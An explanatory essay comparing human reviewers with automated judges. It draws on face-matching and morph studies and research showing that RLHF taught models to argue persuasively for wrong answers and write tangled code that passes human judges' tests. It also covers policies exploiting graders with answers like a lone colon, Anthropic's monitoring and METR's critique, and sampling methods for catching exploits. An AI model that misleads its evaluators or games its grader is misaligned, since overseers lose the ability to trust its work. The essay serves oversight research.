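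## Human review compared with automated checks

People who take over from an automated judge, or check its verdicts, also make mistakes. They would seldom accept a lone colon as an answer or a blank map as a finger, but they often accept strangers' faces, blended photographs and well-argued wrong answers.

### Strangers who match the photo

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office. As each student walked up, the officer saw a photo for ten seconds and decided whether it showed that student. About half of the photos showed someone else. The officers accepted 14% of those and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

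The task was easier than real passport work in some ways. The genuine photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each false photo from a small, varied group of students, while a fraudster can look for a close double. Experience made no measurable difference. In a second test, with pairs of photographs, officers and untrained students, taken together, accepted about 11% of the pairs that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but did better in only one of four conditions.

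The FIDO Alliance's stricter limit for remote face checks is one false accept in 3,000, about 1/400 of the officers' rate. The comparison is unfair to the officers because the researchers tested them with the most similar face available, while certification uses ordinary strangers. Still, few of these errors involve an obvious defect. Telling two similar strangers apart is a hard task for an officer, but a liveness check that accepts a photo with the hands and frame visible has failed at an easy one.

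Officers also varied widely in accuracy. Some made no mistakes, and others scored below 70% on tests where guessing gives 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability. They also point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, which would explain why years of practice don't help.

### Photographs that blend two faces

A morph, a photograph that blends two people's faces, can let both of them use one passport. Someone with a clean record applies with the morph, and the other person then travels on the genuine document.

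Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, found that people often accepted morphs when they had not been warned about them. After brief instruction, people accepted far fewer, and their error rate was about the same as a smartphone's. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, report that the acceptance rate for equal blends of two faces was 68% before instruction and 21% after it. But those morphs had visible flaws, such as the ghostly outline of a second head of hair.

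Kramer and colleagues removed such flaws by hand and repeated the test. Student volunteers approached 1,410 people on a university campus, each with one small printed picture, and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" They then handed over a sheet of tips on spotting morphs and asked whether the picture was a morph.

| Picture shown | Accepted as a photo of the student | Called a morph after reading the tips |
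|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
| Morph of the student and someone else | 49% | 64% |
| Someone else | 16% | 44% |

Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned anything like computer editing before they read the tips. The tips helped somewhat, but people who had read them also suspected more than a third of the genuine photos. In a separate test on single pictures, people were right 54% of the time without tips and 57% with them, where guessing would give 50%.

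A simple statistical model got 68% right. Kramer and colleagues concluded that security agencies should focus on software rather than on training people. But the model had an advantage because it was trained on 172 labelled pictures and the test morphs came from the same procedure. The experiment does not show how well it would detect morphs made another way.

In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison with 469 observers, including border guards, passport staff and forensic examiners, from more than 40 countries. In one experiment, each suspect picture appeared next to a trusted photo from an automatic border gate. In another, 410 observers saw the suspect picture alone. The ranges in the table cover digital and printed pictures, with and without retouching.

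| Judge | Trusted photo shown? | Morphs accepted | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average observer | yes | 35–39% | 37% |
| Deep Feature Difference (algorithm) | yes | 0% | 4–6% |
| LBP-SVM (algorithm) | yes | 0% | 100% |
| Average observer | no | 32–39% | 45–60% |
| Ensemble Features (algorithm) | no | 27–37% | 30–40% |
| Hybrid Features (algorithm) | no | 3–7% | 77–80% |

With a trusted photo, the best algorithm was far better than the average observer. The other algorithm flagged every picture, so an agency would have done better to rely on its staff. Without a trusted photo, Ensemble Features was only moderately better than people, and Hybrid Features flagged most of the morphs but also most of the genuine photos.

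Individual observers' accuracy with a trusted photo ranged from 20% to 99.5%, so the best people matched the best algorithm. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) reports a similarly wide spread among 306 people. Practice may help, since average accuracy in Godage and colleagues' experiment rose from 58% in the first hundred pairs to 69% in the last. The observers saw their scores as they worked, which passport officers normally do not.

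### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Face matching is hard for people even when nothing has adapted to their weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training adapts a model to human weaknesses. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually begins with people rating a model's answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to score well on it.

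Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes and could run tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

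| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's answers were hardly more accurate, but people's overall approval of them rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the reading task, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence for them. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other, which readers noticed.

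In the programming task, the reward imitated people who check a program with two or three simple tests. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the tests its human judges thought up. In one example, its program passed the judge's own tests but only 27% of the full test suite, while its predecessor's program failed the judge's tests but passed 58% of the suite. The judges could not easily follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their tests.

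The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not careless. The reward was at fault, because a model that Wen and colleagues trained on exact correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. Still, the human judges might have done better with more time, and the models were small ones from 2023.

During training, the policy's rewards came from an automated imitation of human judgment, never directly from a person, but what it learned also worked on people. This risk is harder to notice than a master key. A developer who reads a few outputs will notice that a model has begun answering with "{", but may read a persuasive wrong answer and conclude that the model has improved.

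### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

Organisations often keep the automated check and ask a person to review its decisions. This would work well if the two made independent mistakes. Suppose a passport gate wrongly admits 100 impostors, and a supervisor comparing the faces unaided would accept 31% of such pairs. The supervisor should then stop 69 of the 100.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) tested whether people still judge independently when they can see a machine's answer. Students compared 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the other 20%. The researchers told the students that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully.

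When two different people appeared with the label "unresolved", the students got 69% right. The wrong label "same" lowered that to 48%, and the correct label "different" barely raised it, to 70%. The supervisor at the gate sees that the machine has accepted the traveller, so they would stop about 48 of the 100 impostors instead of 69.

In another version, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but accuracy on pairs of different faces was still eight points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right. In a third, every label was correct for the first two-thirds of the session. Once wrong labels appeared, the gap was 39 points. People may therefore be least prepared to catch a machine's errors when it is nearly always right. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because each student saw only three pairs of different faces wrongly labelled "same", and only one in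 the third version.

Doctors show the same tendency. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Because the suggestions were invented, the result measures trust in a machine, not the quality of any real product.

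*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations from an AI system do not consistently reduce people's deference to it and can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong.

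People can also misjudge a good machine result without deferring to the machine. In passport offices, face-recognition software searches a database and returns the most similar faces, and a person then decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) found that untrained people got more than half of these lists wrong, and that passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day did no better. The whole system was therefore roughly half as accurate as the software.

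### The case for automated checks

The simplest argument for automated checks is volume. Each training run by Lyu and colleagues needed 76,800 verdicts. At three minutes per verdict, the limit Wen and colleagues set for reading questions, one person would need 3,840 hours to mark a run, or about two years of full-time work. At the $1.50 to $3 per verdict that Wen and colleagues paid, it would cost between $115,000 and $230,000. Short maths answers are quicker to mark, but even at ten seconds each, a run would take 213 hours. Ofcom's 69 million age checks in six months would need about 200 full-time reviewers working at ten seconds per check.

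Wen and colleagues note that human ratings are usually too expensive to use directly as the reward. Most developers who say they train on human feedback already use an automated judge trained on a limited number of human ratings.

Another argument for automated checks is consistency. *Face matching in a long task* reports that people make errors on 10% to 20% of face pairs even in good conditions, and that neither enforced rest nor switching desks kept their accuracy from falling over a long session. Software doesn't tire, but it can make the same error every time, and a policy can exploit that. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, Egashira and colleagues' policy did not collapse. Reviewers who disagree with one another are also inconsistent, so they may be harder to exploit.

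The strongest argument for automated checks concerns work that people cannot judge unaided. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise such work, often with other models' help. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human labels for harmful answers with a model's judgments, guided by written principles. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had two models argue for opposite answers about a passage that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

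That result supports assisting people more than removing them. Wen and colleagues add that researchers have seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors, which people most need help with.

Some recent advocates make a more modest case for automated judges. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) evaluated a language model that graded answers to patients' questions about surgery. It lists scale, speed and consistent criteria as potential advantages over review by physicians alone, and suggests that such a judge could help choose which cases people should review. The judge's results came close to the physicians', but the study does not treat this as proof that the two are equivalent. It warns that a model grading another model may share its errors, and may be less reliable where safety or context matters.

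### The case against

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attacks on KataGo, and Euan McLean set out the main objection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for supervising advanced AI use one model to score another, and training then pushes the scored model towards whatever gets a high score. Even very capable models have weaknesses, so training amounts to a search for the overseer's weaknesses. The overseer therefore has to remain reliable against a model that keeps adapting to it, and judging ordinary answers well does not show that it can.

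The runs in which Huang's and Zhao's policies learned to fool their graders partly support this argument. Neither policy was planning to deceive anyone, but the argument doesn't require them to.

Supporters of automated checks can reply that policies don't always find exploits. In 24 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, the policy did not exploit its judge, and a policy cannot learn an exploit that it never produces. A judge can also have information that the policy lacks, such as a reference answer, and its developers can update it during training. In Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, the model ranks its own outputs against written criteria on tasks with no checkable answer, and results from tasks with checkable answers keep refining its judgment.

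Critics can answer that updating the judge helps only against the weaknesses the updates cover, as the repeated repairs to KataGo showed. A stronger policy may also produce a wider range of outputs than the small model in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and so expose more of the judge's weaknesses.

DeepSeek used two kinds of automated judge to train *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), since people could not have marked the training answers at that scale. For maths and programming, its developers computed the reward with rules, because they had found that neural reward models could be exploited in large-scale training. They still used reward models for general questions, where rules were not available.

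Supporters also point out that a human judge is no safe alternative if training can teach a model to fool people, and Wen and colleagues' results support this. But the objection to automated oversight holds even if people can be fooled, as long as they notice some failures that an automated judge misses. Zhao and colleagues discovered the collapse of their own training run by reading the outputs, while the automated judge was still giving full marks.

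### What Anthropic monitors and what METR made of it

Laboratories also use automated judges to watch models at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Automated monitors review activity afterward, including activity during training and evaluations. Classifiers can block some actions before they take effect, and proposed code changes are reviewed. The report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. For a monitor, a false accept is a harmful action that it does not flag.

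METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

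METR did a light review of a document and did not test the monitors itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. METR's review still gave outsiders a reason to doubt the monitoring, one they could not have found in the public report.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers a small comparison of human and automated review. OpenAI's engineers reported more than twice as often as the automated review that tests let incomplete fixes pass.

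### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in policing, education and recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

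A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by matching, for example, street camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone lock or a passport gate.

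Having two reviewers check each match separately helps most when their errors are independent. In that case, if each wrongly confirms 14% of false matches, as the Sydney officers did with false photos, both will confirm only 2%. If they defer to the software and each confirms 52%, as the students did with wrong labels, both will confirm 27%. Both figures would be higher if the reviewers found the same faces confusing. An agency could reduce deference to the software by mixing in pairs it had rejected, so that reviewers can't assume every pair is a match.

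These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments move that date to 2 December 2027.

### What 60 checked items can reveal

A team that cannot review everything can review a random sample of what its judge accepted. Suppose an exploit makes up a share p of the accepted items, and a reviewer who sees it always recognises it. The chance that a sample of n items reveals it is:

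chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A team that checks 60 randomly chosen accepted items has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding an exploit that appears in 5% of all accepted items, but only a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of finding one that appears in 0.1%. It would have to check about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding the rarer exploit.

Reviewers sometimes miss a bad item. If they recognise one with probability h, the chance of discovery becomes 1 − (1 − hp)ⁿ. The last column uses h = 0.35 because the readers in one of Wen and colleagues' tests rejected 35% of the wrong answers after training.

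| Share of accepted items with the exploit | Obvious defect (h = 100%) | Persuasive error (h = 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 65% |
| 1% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% |

Even the lower figures are too high, because they count a single rejected answer as a discovery. A team that sees one wrong answer among 60 may take it for an ordinary mistake, although an answer consisting only of a bracket would be much harder to dismiss if it had received full marks.

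Small samples are more useful in training than the last row suggests, because a successful exploit becomes more common as training continues. A team that checks 60 accepted answers every ten steps of a 300-step run will read 1,800 answers, which takes five hours at ten seconds each. The team will probably miss an exploit that appears in 0.1% of accepted answers but catch it soon after it reaches 5%, provided the defect is obvious. Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the judge's, given how much the labels swayed Fysh and Bindemann's students.

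Besides reviewing a random sample, a team can group identical answers and read the ones the judge accepts most often. This can expose master keys, because they are short and recur across many questions. A lone colon accepted on 400 different questions would appear near the top of the list, even if it made up only 0.1% of 400,000 accepted answers. The team would still need the random sample to estimate how common bad answers are and to find exploits that use different words each time.
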